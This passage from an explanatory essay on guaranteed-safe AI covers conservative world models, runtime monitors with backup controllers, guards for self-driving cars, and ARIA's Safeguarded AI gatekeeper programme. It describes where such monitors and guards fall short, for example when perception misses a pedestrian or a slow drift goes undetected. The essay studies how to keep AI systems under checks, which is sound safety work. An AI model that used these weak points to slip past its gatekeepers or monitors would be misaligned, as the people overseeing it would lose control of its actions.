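The critics expect biological risks to be much harder. Another proposal would require machines that make DNA to verify that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics point out that an advanced simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state. These critics expect AI to help with proofs long before it can supply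 the missing models.

Supporters reply that the model behind a guarantee has to be conservative but doesn't have to be precise. A conservative model allows everything that could happen in the real world, and possibly more. To guarantee that a machine never overheats, for instance, an engineer only has to show that its temperature stays below a limit, without predicting what it will be. Dalrymple and colleagues include conservative modelling of all relevant effects, where feasible, in their definition.

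Applied to DNA, the idea is to check whether any of a virus's proteins could get the virus into a human cell, and to refuse to make the virus if one could. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but supporters admit that even this check is beyond current methods. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

The reply largely answers the objection about precision and starting data, provided someone can show that the conservative model includes everything relevant. In the DNA example, the check covers viruses that enter cells, but the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues give for such machines also covers toxic chemicals, which can cause harm without a virus entering a cell.

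A conservative model can also be too cautious to be useful. Suppose a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road two metres ahead. Even with no reaction time, the car can stop in time only below about 19 kilometres per hour. If other drivers may also do anything they are physically able to do, no speed is safe, and the verifier will report dangers that almost never occur.

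Researchers who verify AI-based driving systems therefore recommend models that, like interval MDPs, combine open choices with uncertain probabilities. The car's verification could then use an upper limit on how often pedestrians step out, but someone would have to estimate that limit.

The same researchers suggest having a program work backwards from the system to find the weakest assumptions about the environment that would make the system safe. For the car, one such assumption might be that nobody enters the road within its stopping distance. Ideally the car's own sensors can monitor the assumption, so that the car can slow down when the assumption is in doubt. Early work has shown that this is feasible in simple cases.

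Supporters have also limited the scope of the proposal. They consider it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and more promising for electrical grids and supply chains. In doing so, they concede much of the criticism. The examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' original paper include a household robot, a medical adviser that needs a model of the human body, and a system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate.

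### Checks while the system runs

The supporters' other main answer is to keep checking the model after release. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about the road.

The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks whether that condition holds. Such monitoring is therefore useful even to people who believe the guarantee, although one critic has objected that it would be pointless for them. For example, an airline can trust a proof about its autopilot and still want to know when the aircraft has left the conditions the proof covers.

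Run-time checks can also shorten how long the model has to be right. In one design, the verifier proves only that after the next step or two, a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety, not that the main controller is safe for the whole mission. With ε = 0.001, the model is right for two steps with probability 0.998. Over a long mission it will probably still be wrong at some point, so the backup must also be able to recover from some of those errors.

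Runtime monitoring with a backup controller addresses the objection that the world may change after deployment, as long as the change becomes visible before it causes irreversible harm. It helps little with a small rise in the probability of a rare event, which a monitor may need thousands of observations to detect. It also does not help when the first error is catastrophic, such as the release of a pathogen, because the backup controller cannot undo it.

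### When the model comes from a camera

A monitor can respond only to what the sensors and the software behind them report. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, explain why this is a problem for autonomous vehicles. Engineers design a traditional control system using a model of its surroundings, and the system reads its sensors directly. A self-driving car builds much of its model while driving, using machine learning to interpret camera images and other data. It chooses its actions using this model, which contains the road layout and the positions of other road users.

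In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, engineers must understand almost completely how a critical system works before anyone can be confident in it. A neural network doesn't meet that standard, because nobody can analyse how it reaches its outputs and tests can cover only a fraction of the situations it will meet. Nobody can therefore assure the accuracy of the model it helps to build. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the opposing view that analysis, testing and restrictions can provide some assurance for such components, and they see value in combining the two views.

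A self-driving car can use a guard, a separate and simpler program that checks each proposed action by simulating it in the car's model of the road. Engineers can verify the guard by traditional methods, but if the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the model, and the guard approves an action that hits them.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards that use a different, much simpler model. For example, automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, can work with radar and a few equations of vehicle motion. Engineers can give strong assurance for it within a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it does nothing about other hazards, and an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

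Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system between the main system and the emergency brake to make such stops less frequent. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A safety system with its own learned model might detect earlier that the object could be dangerous and make the car change lanes. It only has to reduce how often the emergency brake acts, not guarantee safety. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the two learned models to fail somewhat independently, but warn that it is hard to show how much this helps in a particular case. The reviewer should therefore ask for data on how often both fail together.

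In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby would like to make the main model itself more dependable. Most perception systems work backwards from an image to the objects that may have caused it. The alternative is to predict from the current model what the sensors should report next and correct the model when the prediction is wrong. The prediction errors provide a continuous check on the model's accuracy, and a large error can trigger slower, more careful analysis. They present this as a research direction and do not test it.

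They consider language models even harder to assure, because these typically have no explicit model of the world that a guard could inspect. They accept that implicit models may emerge in training but consider them unpredictable. For some outputs, an external check can take the place of a world model. For example, if a language model writes a computer program, a verifier can try to prove the program correct and return a counterexample when the proof fails.

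### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a research programme that started under Dalrymple in 2024 and is funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

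The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a plan to train specialised AI systems for the work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that training went to software tools for building models and proofs.

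The second change moved the applications towards cybersecurity. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists a total budget of £59 million and eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, but the first round, which includes work on pharmaceutical supply chains, continues to its scheduled end. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

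ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure to build world models. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The change therefore doesn't show that the critics were right about physical systems, but it delays evidence that could prove them wrong. Ammann still plans to extend the work to physical systems as the tools mature. The tools are meant to represent known probabilities and uncertainty about probabilities, and to check during operation whether observations fit the model.

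Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". She also lists as an open problem how the recipient of a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them.

Software is an easier place to start because its environment model can be much smaller. The model has to describe which inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do, but not how a human body works or how people drive. It can still leave out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
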